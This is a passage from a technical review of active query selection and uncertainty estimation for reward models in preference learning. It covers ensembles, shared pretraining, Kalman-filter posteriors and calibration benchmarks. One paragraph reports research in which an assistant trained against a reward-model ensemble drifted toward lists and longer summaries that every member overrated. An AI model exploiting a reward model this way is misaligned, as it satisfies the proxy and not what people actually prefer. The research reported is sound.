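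Another odd result was that random selection did worse with an ensemble than with a single network. Clarke had seen the same pattern early in the project and traced it to his code, which wasn't putting the rewards of all ensemble members on the same scale. He doesn't explain why it appeared again here. The active methods all used ensembles, so the fairest comparison is with the random ensemble, over which their advantage is larger.

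The number of candidates drawn per label limits how much any selection rule can achieve. Clarke followed Christiano and colleagues in drawing ten candidates for every label, because scoring every possible pair takes too long. Perfect selection can therefore increase the share of a rare kind of query by at most a factor of ten. In the lava gridworld, it could raise the share of pairs that show the goal from 2% to 20%. If only one pair in 10,000 were informative, perfect selection would find one for every 1,000 labels. In the gridworld without lava, about 31% of random pairs already show the goal, so selection could increase that share only about threefold.

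Active selection therefore helps most when informative pairs are uncommon but still appear in the pool. Clarke was unsure whether the ten-to-one ratio would be enough in more complicated tasks. He suggested finding informative pairs more efficiently in those tasks, or training agents to produce behaviour that is useful to ask about.

### Whether the findings transfer

Clarke concludes that active selection is unlikely to help if a task needs few labels, because uncertainty estimates tend to be poorly calibrated with so little data. It is also unlikely to help if the agent rarely produces informative behaviour. He expects it to beat random selection between these extremes, but is unsure whether results from such small tasks will hold in more complicated ones.

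Some later results fit the first part of this conclusion. In *PEBBLE* (2021), which trained simulated robots from comparisons, selecting queries by disagreement or entropy beat random selection for a four-legged robot but not on two simpler walking tasks. Each experiment had ten runs. Shin and colleagues varied the number of randomly chosen labels given to their ensemble before active selection began. Selecting by disagreement helped most with 50 initial labels and less with 25 or 100. They suggest that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to learn a good reward model without active selection.

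*Uni-RLHF* (2024) found that selection by ensemble disagreement outperformed random selection on simulated robot data with only 100 crowdsourced labels, including 20 that the researchers chose at random to start the ensemble. The number of labels an ensemble needs to be useful probably depends on the task, so neither Clarke's 30 labels in CartPole nor the 50 in image classification is a general threshold.

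The sparse reward that produced the labels is a larger problem for the lava result, and Clarke admits that it made his gridworlds far from ideal. The program labelled two steps as equal unless one of them reached the goal or the lava, whereas a person might prefer the step that moves towards the goal. Christiano and colleagues saw this difference in the racing game Enduro, where the agent rarely passed another car by chance, so the true reward gave it little to learn from. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, and agents trained on their answers did better than agents trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm. If people judged the gridworld in this way, many of the tied pairs would become informative, and random selection might do much better.

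## Ensembles of fine-tuned language models that are too alike

Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, rather than from random weights as in the Atari and CartPole experiments. Pretraining lets them learn from far fewer comparisons, but it also gives every member of an ensemble nearly the same starting point. Gleave and Irving tested active learning with such an ensemble in 2022, and knew of no earlier attempt to select human comparisons for a fine-tuned language model.

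To build each member, they copied a small version of DeepMind's Gopher language model, replaced its final layer with a randomly initialised one that outputs a reward, and fine-tuned the whole network on comparisons. The members also trained on different data, because each label counted either twice or not at all for a given member, with equal probability. Each member therefore learned from about half the labels.

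The comparisons came from an existing dataset in which people had judged machine-written summaries of Reddit posts. It had 92,858 comparisons for training and 50,719 for testing. Another 2,284 comparisons of news summaries tested the models on less familiar text.

### The test against random selection

The main test used ensemble members with 417 million parameters and collected 4,096 labels, choosing each comparison to label from 16 drawn at random. Gleave and Irving tried uncertainty sampling, disagreement and Thompson sampling, which picks a random ensemble member and selects the comparison that member gives the highest reward. Over five random seeds, none of these methods significantly outperformed random selection on the Reddit or news summaries. A smaller test with 1,024 labels had the same result.

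The failure of Thompson sampling is weak evidence about the ensemble, because a summary with a high predicted reward isn't necessarily informative. Disagreement matters more, since it depends directly on the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

The test could easily have missed a modest gain. With all 92,858 labels, the 417M model agreed with people on 61.8% of the test comparisons (95% confidence interval ±3 points), about 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Training on 4,096 random labels, about 1/23 as many, would already provide part of that gain, so even excellent selection could probably have added only a few points.

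The ensemble also had to choose new labels before it had trained properly on the earlier ones. Gleave and Irving selected all the labels during the first pass of training, then shuffled them and trained on them again, so when a member scored a new comparison, it had seen each earlier label at most once. Clarke's reward models, by contrast, trained on all the existing labels before each new choice.

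### What the oracle labeller measured

The tie with random selection could have come from poor uncertainty estimates, a poor acquisition function or a pool of equally informative comparisons. Gleave and Irving tried to isolate the estimates with a second experiment:

1. They trained a reward model, the oracle, on the full set of human labels. For each pair of summaries, the oracle gives a probability that the first is better.
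2. They drew new labels from these probabilities. If the oracle gives 0.7, the first summary wins with probability 0.7.
3. They trained a new ensemble on a subset of the new labels.
4. For each test pair, they computed the variance of the members' predictions. They also computed the ensemble's error, using the KL divergence, which is zero when its prediction matches the oracle's probability and grows as the two move apart.
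5. They ranked the pairs by variance and by error and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

The oracle is necessary because a human label is only a single answer. If an ensemble predicts a 0.7 probability that a person prefers the first summary and the person picks the second, the prediction may be wrong, or the person may have given the less likely answer. The oracle provides the true probability, so the error doesn't include label noise. The ensemble doesn't select any queries in this experiment, so a poor acquisition function can't lower the correlation.

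The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42, and it rose modestly with model size. Bootstrapping raised the correlation slightly, but not significantly. Since the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, Gleave and Irving conclude that poor estimates of epistemic uncertainty largely explain why active learning failed.

However, even with an exact posterior, the correlation between spread and error would be well below 1, because a wide spread makes a large error more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose the correct spread is twice as wide on half of the test pairs as on the other half, and errors follow a normal distribution with that spread. A pair from the wide half then has a larger error than a pair from the narrow half only about 70% of the time, and the rank correlation is about 0.35. The correlation would be about 0.65 if the spread were five times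 as wide, and zero if it were the same on every pair.

The experiment rules out the acquisition function as a cause of the low correlation (0.36), but it can't fully distinguish poor estimates from good estimates on comparisons that are all about equally uncertain. Computing a near-exact posterior for the same data would have shown how high the correlation could go.

Gleave and Irving also extrapolate that ensembles of thousands of models might be accurate enough, which seems optimistic. With three members and normally distributed predictions, the standard error of the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself. With 42 members, it is about 22% of the variance. We would therefore expect some of the rise from 0.25 to 0.36 just from measuring the same spread more precisely. Adding more members built in the same way would remove the little noise that remains, but it wouldn't produce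 the kinds of disagreement that this way of building them leaves out.

### Shared pretraining and its rivals

Gleave and Irving suspect that the estimates were poor because the ensemble members came from a single pretrained model and so remained too similar. They say a reward model must stay close to the pretrained network to benefit from it, but that this makes the ensemble less diverse. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models separately. They didn't test this, so their explanation is an inference from the low correlation.

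The explanation also requires shared pretraining to reduce disagreement more on some comparisons than on others. If it reduced every disagreement by the same factor, the ranking of comparisons and the correlation would stay the same. An uneven reduction is plausible, because similar starting weights hide uncertainty mainly where the labels provide no evidence.

Having only 16 candidates per label probably did little harm, so it is a weak alternative explanation. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 candidates is on average 1.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the best 4,096 comparisons in the whole training set average 2.1. Choosing from 16 can increase the share of a rare kind of comparison by a factor of up to 16, compared with up to 23 when choosing from the whole set.

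Label noise, which varied widely between comparisons, is a better explanation. Gleave and Irving attribute the failure of uncertainty sampling to this variation. Selecting comparisons by disagreement shouldn't favour noisy ones, but noise also limits how much information any answer can provide. If two equally likely reward functions assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the same answer, learning the answer provides about 0.53 bits, compared with only 0.03 bits if the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

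The task may also have been too narrow. Reddit posts cover many subjects, but judging summaries of them is more uniform than judging open-ended dialogue. Gleave and Irving acknowledge that random selection may be a strong baseline for this task. They suggest estimating the best possible result by repeatedly choosing the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out comparisons. If even this method barely improved on random selection, better uncertainty estimates would help little with this pool of comparisons.

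### Reward models with separate pretraining

Evidence from image classification already supported part of the explanation. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) found that, when labels are scarce, ensembles work better if their members differ in pretraining rather than in fine-tuning. *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) compared ensembles of five networks fine-tuned from one pretrained network with ensembles of five networks pretrained separately. Separate pretraining raised accuracy by 0.2 to 2.4 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the type of pretraining.

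They also averaged the weights of two networks that shared their pretraining, in varying proportions, and found no large drop in accuracy at any proportion. This suggests that the two had settled in the same region of good solutions. Higher learning rates could push networks out of this region, but the networks and their ensemble then became less accurate, in line with Gleave and Irving's trade-off. A more careful search within the region recovered some of the benefit of separate pretraining. On a dataset of scenes, it raised accuracy from 62.2% to 64.2%, close to the 64.7% from separate pretraining.

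Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, made the same comparison with reward models for text. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test data.

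To measure how alike the reward models were, Eisenstein and colleagues had each model in a pair choose the best of the same 16 responses to a prompt. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time. The table shows how often the reward models agreed.

| Task | Parameters | Same pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 220M | 70% | 45% |
| Reddit summaries | 770M | 65% | 39% |
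| Reddit summaries | 3B | 57% | 40% |
| Assistant dialogue | 220M | 62% | 41% |
| Assistant dialogue | 770M | 58% | 41% |
| Assistant dialogue | 3B | 55% | 44% |

Shared pretraining clearly makes reward models more alike. This effect is smaller at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Models with the same pretraining still differed substantially, choosing different responses more than 40% of the time at the largest size.

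A second measure is closer to what Gleave and Irving's explanation requires. Eisenstein and colleagues used a 3B reward model to choose the best of 64 summaries, then scored its choices with other reward models. The first model gave its own choices an average reward of 2.88. Models that shared its pretraining gave them 2.63, and models pretrained separately gave them 2.35. The gap was less than half as large with shared pretraining, so shared pretraining reduced disagreement about the summaries that the first model was most likely to overrate.

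The extra diversity also improved the ensembles' results. For Reddit posts, they chose the best of 64 summaries by the average reward of five 3B models. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary better than an ordinary one 90.0% of the time when the members were pretrained separately and 87.3% when they shared their pretraining, compared with 85.3% for a single reward model. The advantage was smaller for dialogue, where a second automatic judge found no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble. On a third task, which rewarded factual summaries, the two hardly differed.

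Reward models that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the rewards from an ensemble of such models, about half of its answers became lists, compared with 8% of the answers in the human comparisons, and summaries doubled in length. All the members gave these changes higher rewards, so disagreement between them did not reveal the problem. If a pool contained such answers, selecting by disagreement would tend to miss them, even though human labels for them could correct a serious error.

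These experiments support the claim that shared pretraining makes reward models too similar, but they don't show that this caused the tie in active learning. Eisenstein and colleagues selected responses, not queries for people to label. They released all 15 pretrained models, so other researchers could repeat the oracle experiment, once with ensemble members from a single pretraining run and once with members from five. If separate pretraining raised the correlation substantially, the explanation would be much stronger. Repeating the active-learning test would show whether the improvement reduced the number of labels needed.

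### How much diversity shared training removes

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured the effect of shared training more precisely, using models that predict the next piece of text. They define an ensemble's spread as the average loss of its members minus the loss of their combined prediction. If all the members agree, combining them doesn't reduce the loss, so the spread is zero.

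They trained small language models part of the way, made copies, and continued training each copy on the remaining data in a different order. Let $b$ be the amount of training before the split and $T$ the total. Compared with entirely separate training, the share of the spread lost was approximately

$$0.857\left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Splitting halfway through training therefore loses about 63% of the spread. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters from models 62.5% of the way through training. Pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of fully trained copies from the same point. By the formula, those copies keep about 31% of the spread from separate training, so the adapters keep roughly 8% to 15%.

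These percentages don't carry over directly to reward models, which share almost all of their training. The formula fails in that range, since at $b = T$ it gives a loss of 86%, when the copies are identical and the loss must be 100%. Reward models also switch to a new task after the split, and learning it may create differences that more training on the same kind of text would not.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested whether spread predicts error, using larger public language models and a stronger model as the oracle. For the largest members of four model families, spread explained between 27% and 54% of the variance in error. Gleave and Irving's best correlation corresponds to about 13%, but the results aren't directly comparable. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues average the errors of individual members, and that average includes the spread itself, so some correlation is guaranteed. In addition,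 the 54% comes from pairs that combine two generations of Qwen models, which differ in training data as well as starting weights.

Disagreement between ensemble members can't reveal errors that arise because the models are too small, since every member shares them. Gleave and Irving's 417M model agreed with people on 62% of its test comparisons, while the largest reward model that Eisenstein and colleagues trained reached 79.5% on comparisons from the same collection. Some of what the smaller model treated as noise was therefore probably predictable. More labels, however well chosen, would do little to correct such errors.

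Rewarding disagreement during training doesn't easily solve the problem either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it increased the spread at every model size, but the members became less accurate and the ensemble gained little overall.

### Adapters and reward heads

Many recent ensembles share even more than Gleave and Irving's did. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward heads use the same frozen 2-billion-parameter model, and each head has only 2,048 weights. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) warns that such heads can become nearly identical if only their random starting weights differ. To prevent heads from converging, *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps each one close to its own starting weights. Better training can keep the heads different, but no set of heads can recover a distinction that a frozen model has discarded.

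Adapters also change the inner layers, so they can differ more, but how much they differ depends heavily on training. *POETS* (2026) trained several adapters on a shared 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that a suitable learning rate for the adapters made the ensemble diverse despite the shared weights. In *ST-LoRA* (2026), which labels regions of agricultural images, adapters were less diverse than fully trained networks on every measure when the learning rate was constant. Varying the learning rate made the adapters more diverse and the full networks less diverse. When altered copies of the training images were also used, the adapters were nearly as diverse as the full networks overall and had higher mutual information, which BALD uses to score disagreement.

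The adapters that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested had far less spread than separately pretrained models, but that is a much more demanding standard than separately fine-tuned models. None of these measurements shows whether the adapters disagree about the right inputs. A high learning rate can make adapters disagree on questions that the labels have already settled, and a learner that selects by disagreement would then waste queries on them.

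Reward models that start from the same language model can learn different preferences if their training requires it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trained eight reward models from fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B so that the share of models favouring each response matched the share of people who preferred it. The models ranked new responses in clearly different ways. But these differences reflect disagreement between people, which would remain even with unlimited labels, so they are a poor guide to where more labels are needed.

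Separate starting weights don't guarantee diverse predictions either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) trained graph neural networks from independent random starts and found that their weights differed but their predictions were nearly the same. The networks still agreed on shifted data, where their errors grew. Pretraining several language models separately could therefore take a lot of compute and still produce an ensemble that is too confident about unfamiliar comparisons.

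## Five approximate posteriors compared on robot-control data

Reward models for simulated robots are much smaller than those for text, so researchers can retrain them hundreds of times and test several approximate posteriors on the same data. In an early comparison of this kind, Shin and colleagues tested two approximate posteriors, an ensemble of seven networks and dropout with 30 passes. They paired each with two acquisition functions, disagreement and information gain. The queries came from recorded simulations, and a program labelled them using the true reward. The researchers then used each learned reward to train a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, on the same recordings.

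The table shows how well these policies did on five tasks. A score of 0 matches a policy that acts at random, and 100 matches one trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over three runs.

| Task | Random queries | Ensemble, disagreement | Ensemble, information gain | Dropout, disagreement | Dropout, information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
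| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Traffic merging | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
| Robot kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Ensemble disagreement beat random selection by 15 to 25 points on four tasks and lost by 21 on traffic merging, although the paper's discussion reports a win on all five. Information gain with the ensemble beat random selection on three tasks, by 4 to 79 points. Dropout beat random selection only in the small maze when used with disagreement, and on no task when used with information gain.

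Three runs are too few to trust most of these gaps. Shin and colleagues also report an average that gives the middle run four times the weight of each of the others. By this measure, ensemble disagreement's lead over random selection shrinks from 15 points to 1 in the medium maze and from 18 to 2 on HalfCheetah, but grows from 25 to 63 in the kitchen. If both averages cover the same runs, one of the three random-selection runs in the medium maze must have scored below zero, and that run accounts for much of the 15-point lead.

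The methods also rank differently by policy score than by accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is a more direct measure. After ten rounds of questions, dropout with disagreement was more accurate than random selection on all six tasks for which the researchers report accuracy. In the medium maze it predicted 79.5% of comparisons correctly, against 68.6% for random selection, yet its policy was worse. On traffic merging, random selection gave the least accurate reward model but the best policy. When the researchers trained policies with a different algorithm, ensemble disagreement fell below random selection in both mazes. A policy's score therefore depends on more than how well the learner chose its questions.

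### Five methods on the same twelve tasks

Zhou and Biyik compared more methods over more runs and judged them mainly by how well they predicted held-out labels. The twelve tasks involve simulated walkers and runners, a robot hand twirling a pen, and a ball moving through mazes. Each query shows two 50-step clips. A program drew the labels from the Bradley-Terry model with $\beta = 7$, so 5% to 15% of them favoured the worse clip. Every method started with eight labels and then received 60 more, and the researchers ran each experiment with 12 random seeds.

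The reward models had two hidden layers of 64 units. For HalfCheetah, which has 17 sensor readings, this comes to about 5,400 weights. The five methods represent uncertainty about those weights differently:

- The ensemble has five networks with different starting weights and training order.
- Dropout switches off units with probability 0.3 and makes 100 passes through one network.
- The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to all the weights, which is practical for a network this small.
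- Last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo trains a network by gradient descent and then samples only the weights of its final layer.
- The researchers' own method, PreferenceEKF, updates a Gaussian over 200 combinations of the weights with a Kalman filter.

Last-layer sampling is the closest of these to the earlier robotics work on linear rewards, because with the earlier layers fixed, the reward is linear in their 64 outputs. This lets a sampler explore the possible weights thoroughly. Zhou and Biyik used the No-U-Turn sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that sets its own path length. They ran it for 520 iterations after each answer and kept 100 samples, which should be close to the exact posterior for the final layer. The updates they describe rerun only the sampler, so the earlier layers appear to have been trained on the eight initial labels.

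### How the Kalman filter learns from one answer

A Kalman filter tracks a moving object by maintaining a Gaussian estimate of its position and correcting the estimate after each noisy measurement. Zhou and Biyik use the same method to estimate the reward model's weights, with the person's answers as the measurements. A Gaussian over all 5,400 weights would need a covariance matrix with 29 million entries, so they restrict the Gaussian to a 200-dimensional subspace, where the matrix has only 40,000 entries.

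To find this subspace, they train the network on the eight initial labels for 420 steps, discard the first 20 and save the weights at every second step after that. The 200 saved copies show in which directions training moved the weights. The main directions become the columns of a matrix $A$, and the weights of the reward model become

$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

where $\theta_*$ is the last saved copy. The filter only has to learn the 200 numbers in $z$. Each starts with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.07.

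Let $\mu$ be the current mean of $z$ and $\Sigma$ its covariance. After a person compares clips $a$ and $b$, the algorithm does the following:

1. It adds a little variance, $\Sigma^- = \Sigma + 0.0001\,I$, which guards against overfitting.
2. It uses $\mu$ to predict the probability $\hat p$ that the person prefers $a$.
3. It computes how fast this probability changes with each entry of $z$, which is $h = \hat p(1-\hat p)\,g$, where $g$ is the gradient of $R(a) - R(b)$.
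4. It computes the variance to expect in the answer, $S = h^\top \Sigma^- h + V$, where $V = 0.07$ allows for noise.
5. It computes the gain $K = \Sigma^- h / S$ and updates the estimate:

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat p), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma^- - S\,KK^\top$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $a$ and 0 otherwise. A surprising answer moves the mean further. The mean moves mostly in directions that are still uncertain and affect this comparison, and the variance shrinks in the same directions. An "extended" Kalman filter replaces a curved function with its slope, as in step 3. Because the slope changes as the estimate moves, the researchers recompute it several times for each answer.

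The filter is fast because it never has to revisit old answers. A run with active selection took about 12 minutes, compared with 355 for Laplace and 780 for last-layer sampling. Part of that gap exists because the other methods were allowed to retrain on all the labels after every answer. When Zhou and Biyik gave every method the same small amount of computation per answer, the ensemble, dropout and Laplace failed to learn, but last-layer sampling still worked.

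### Where the filter departs from the exact posterior

Step 4 treats a yes-or-no answer as a number with Gaussian noise of fixed variance. Zhou and Biyik describe a $V$ of 0.07 as shifting the predicted probability by roughly 0.07, but 0.07 is a variance, so the standard deviation is about 0.26. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the variance of an answer is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, which is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain.

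The mismatch changes how much weight the filter gives each label. In the Laplace formula, a label adds $\hat p(1-\hat p)\,gg^\top$ to the inverse covariance. The filter adds $\hat p^2(1-\hat p)^2\,gg^\top/V$, which is $\hat p(1-\hat p)/V$ times as much. A label counts about 3.6 times as much as it should when $\hat p = 0.5$, 1.3 times when $\hat p = 0.9$ and 0.3 times when $\hat p = 0.98$. The full version in the paper's appendix treats the probabilities of the two options as separate measurements, which doubles these factors.

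After one answer to query B in the two-feature example, the filter moves the estimate of $w_2$ about twice as far as it should and understates the uncertainty. The exact posterior is $0.41 \pm 0.91$. A single pass of the filter gives $0.94 \pm 0.73$, and recomputing the slope until the estimate settles gives $0.87 \pm 0.79$.

Good settings can offset some of this error, but finding them takes data. Zhou and Biyik searched over the noise levels and found that performance was sensitive to all of them. With a large starting variance and a small $V$, predictions improved over the first few questions and then steadily got worse. With the opposite settings, the model barely learned. Someone with 60 labels from a new person may not have enough spare data to repeat that search.

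The subspace can also leave out uncertainty entirely. In the two-feature example, the saved copies would differ only in $w_1$, so a subspace built from those differences would exclude $w_2$. The estimated uncertainty for query B would then be exactly zero, as it was with frozen features that omitted $x_2$. In the experiments, only eight labels determined the directions that training explored.

Randomly chosen directions would usually include part of $w_2$. Zhou and Biyik tried them on one task and found that they worked worse than the trained ones in small subspaces but matched and sometimes beat them as the dimension grew. With random directions and no initial labels, the filter still predicted better than the other four methods. Neither test measured whether the filter chose different questions.

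### What choosing the queries added

The main measure was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out labels, averaged over the course of the 60 questions. Higher is better, and a model that always predicts 0.5 scores −0.69 with natural logarithms. For each method, Zhou and Biyik tested whether an active version, which chooses queries by information gain, beat one that chooses them at random. They also tested the active filter against the active version of each other method. The table's first two columns combine both sets of differences to show how each version compares with the active filter, so rounding could put them off by about 0.01.

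| Method | Active | Random | Gain from selection | p-value | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.077 | 0.59 |
| Last-layer sampling | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | < 0.001 | 1.92 |
| Ensemble | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 | < 0.001 | 4.93 |
| Laplace | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.011 | 0.90 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.825 | −0.36 |

Active selection clearly helped the ensemble and slightly helped Laplace and last-layer sampling. It didn't help dropout, and the filter's gain was small and not statistically significant. Last-layer sampling has a large Cohen's d even though its gain of 0.03 is a quarter of the ensemble's. This is because Cohen's d divides the gain by the standard deviation between runs, and the runs for last-layer sampling were very consistent.

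The posterior approximation mattered more than how queries were chosen. With random queries, the filter scored about 0.04 higher than the ensemble did with queries chosen by information gain. When all methods used information gain, the filter scored significantly higher than the ensemble ($d = 2.26$), Laplace ($d = 5.17$) and dropout ($d = 5.23$). Its lead of 0.01 over last-layer sampling was not significant ($p = 0.064$, $d = 0.57$).

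Some of the ensemble's disadvantage comes from having only five members. In a separate test with three seeds, its final log-likelihood was −0.52 with five networks and −0.31 with 100. The filter scored −0.22 with five samples and −0.26 with 100, so it doesn't need many samples to predict well. Dropout scored between −0.61 and −0.82 at every number of passes tested, often worse than always predicting 0.5, because extra passes don't correct a badly fitted network.

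Zhou and Biyik also tried disagreement and entropy as acquisition functions. Information gain was the only one with which active selection did at least as well as random selection for all five methods. In their appendix, they say that all five beat random selection with information gain, but their significance tests don't support this for dropout or the filter.

Active selection by disagreement or entropy didn't beat random selection for the filter or last-layer sampling, the two best methods overall. Disagreement did especially badly for the filter on one of the pen-twirling tasks and one of the mazes. A likely reason is that disagreement was measured by the variance of the predicted labels, which amounts to counting votes. Like entropy, vote counting tends to pick near-ties, whose labels are close to random. The failure of these two rules is therefore only weak evidence about the posterior,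 since both did worse than information gain with the same samples.

### Why the filter gained so little

The filter had the lowest expected calibration error of the five methods, which Zhou and Biyik take as a sign of a good approximate posterior. The evidence is thin, because they measured calibration error on one walking task with three seeds. The active ensemble did slightly better than the filter on the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome. Calibration plots across all twelve tasks broadly support the filter's result, with the filter and last-layer sampling closest to the observed frequencies.

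Yet these two methods gained much less from choosing their queries than the ensemble did. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good ranking of queries, and the filter may rank the pool poorly, perhaps because eight labels are too few to find a good subspace.

The filter may also have had little room to improve. If 10% of the labels favour the worse clip, even the true reward can't predict them all. The true reward's average log-likelihood would be about −0.33 if every pair were equally noisy, and about −0.14 if all the errors were on exact toss-ups. The filter's final scores in the test of sample sizes, between −0.22 and −0.29, are within this range. The ensemble started with a lower score, so the same improvement in its questions could have produced a larger gain.

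Last-layer sampling makes me lean towards this second explanation. Its posterior is close to exact for the weights it covers, but it gained only 0.03. If a poor approximation were the main obstacle, we would expect last-layer sampling to gain more than an ensemble of five networks. The comparison isn't decisive, because last-layer sampling ignores all uncertainty about the features, and most of the useful questions may be ones that would reduce that uncertainty.

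Swapping queries between methods would help show whether the filter's small gain comes from poor uncertainty estimates or from a lack of room for improvement. Researchers could use the filter to choose 60 queries and train an ensemble on the answers, then use the ensemble to choose queries for training the filter. If the ensemble learned as well from the filter's queries as from its own, the filter's uncertainty estimates would be good enough, and the lack of room for improvement would explain its small gain. If the ensemble learned no better than from random queries, poor estimates would explain it. Zhou and Biyik always trained each method on the queries it had chosen itself, so their results can't distinguish the two explanations.

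### Human labels and larger inputs

None of the five methods gained from active selection when the labels came from people. Zhou and Biyik used the crowdsourced comparisons from *Uni-RLHF* and found that every method predicted them poorly. They suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which a single reward model can't represent. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by fitting a model to one annotator at a time. Active selection did help in the original *Uni-RLHF* experiments, so it can help with human labels.

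Shin and colleagues found little benefit with human labels either. Six people each labelled 100 randomly chosen pairs from the medium maze, and the learner then picked 15 from each person's set. On average, ensemble disagreement produced a policy that scored 117, slightly worse than the 120 from random selection, while the true reward gave 135. When all 600 labels were pooled, the two methods performed equally well. The researchers attribute the lack of benefit to the small pools, which certainly gave the learner less to choose from.

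For tasks with camera images, Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 150 labels, froze it, and ran the filter on a 500-dimensional subspace of the small reward head above it. The filter predicted about as well as an ensemble, and the benefit of active selection varied across the three tasks. Like last-layer methods, this version depends on frozen features. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their approach would work for reward models the size of today's large pretrained models.

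### Why the policies ended up similar

Zhou and Biyik also trained policies on the rewards from each method, with five seeds per task. The methods differed widely in log-likelihood, which measures how well they predicted preferences, but the resulting policies performed similarly. All did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse.

The recordings probably explain part of this. Shin and colleagues found that the reward barely matters on many standard datasets. On recordings of a moderately skilled HalfCheetah, a policy trained on the true reward scored 4,096 and one trained with every reward set to zero scored 3,898. When all rewards are zero, the algorithm they used imitates the recorded actions, so good recordings give a good policy. In the small maze, where the recordings show a ball travelling to random places, setting the rewards to zero cut the score from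 104 to 55. Zhou and Biyik's tasks include expert recordings of the robot hand, on which the quality of the reward model may hardly matter.

Information gain can also favour questions that don't help the policy, such as which of two falls is better when the agent can already walk. *DUO* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tried to avoid such questions while training agents in simulation by favouring recordings that the current policy would be likely to produce. It ranks the resulting queries by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions of three reward networks, then groups similar queries and asks one from each group.

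This method outperformed *PEBBLE* and four later methods on most of seven walking and manipulation tasks, with five runs each. Feng and colleagues report that performance fell when they removed relevance, uncertainty or diversity one at a time. Uncertainty therefore seems to help even when the queries are already relevant and varied, but the researchers don't say how much, and they don't describe a version that uses uncertainty alone. Timing also mattered on a four-legged walking task, where all the competing methods improved when the researchers spread the same 1,000 queries over a longer part of training, without changing how those methods estimated uncertainty.

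## How well calibrated reward uncertainty is in language models

Retraining a reward model after every answer takes far more computation for text than for robot control, so *RewardUQ* tests the uncertainty estimates directly. It trains four kinds of reward model on fixed sets of comparisons and checks how well their predictions and confidence intervals match held-out labels. It leaves out downstream uses to separate the quality of the estimates from the effects of further training.

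| Method | Where the spread comes from | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on one frozen language model | 32B |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head | 4B |
| Dropout | 20 dropout masks before the last layer of a fine-tuned model | 4B |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation for one linear layer on a frozen model | 32B |

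The dropout method fine-tunes the language model itself on the comparisons instead of adding a separate reward head. It treats $\lambda \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities of a response after and before this training. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a response that has become twice as likely gets a reward of 0.07.

The researchers started from Qwen 3 general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork-Reward-V2 models are Qwen 3 models that their developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

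### What the measures reward

Each method gives a response a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which form the confidence interval $r \pm \beta u$. Here $\beta$ sets the width of the interval. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. For example, if the rewards are 1.8 and 0.6 and $\beta u$ is 0.5 for both, the intervals run from 1.3 to 2.3 and from 0.1 to 1.1, so the prediction counts as confident. The predicted probability that the first response is preferred is 0.77. Its lower bound is 0.55, based on the smallest difference in reward that the intervals allow (0.2), and its upper bound is 0.90, based on the largest (2.2).

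Let CT be the share of comparisons on which the model is confident and right, CF the share on which it is confident and wrong, and $W$ the share it gets right overall. The ranking score is

$$\mathrm{RS} = \frac{\mathrm{CT}}{W + 0.2\,(1-W)} - \frac{\mathrm{CF}}{(1-W) + 0.2\,W}$$

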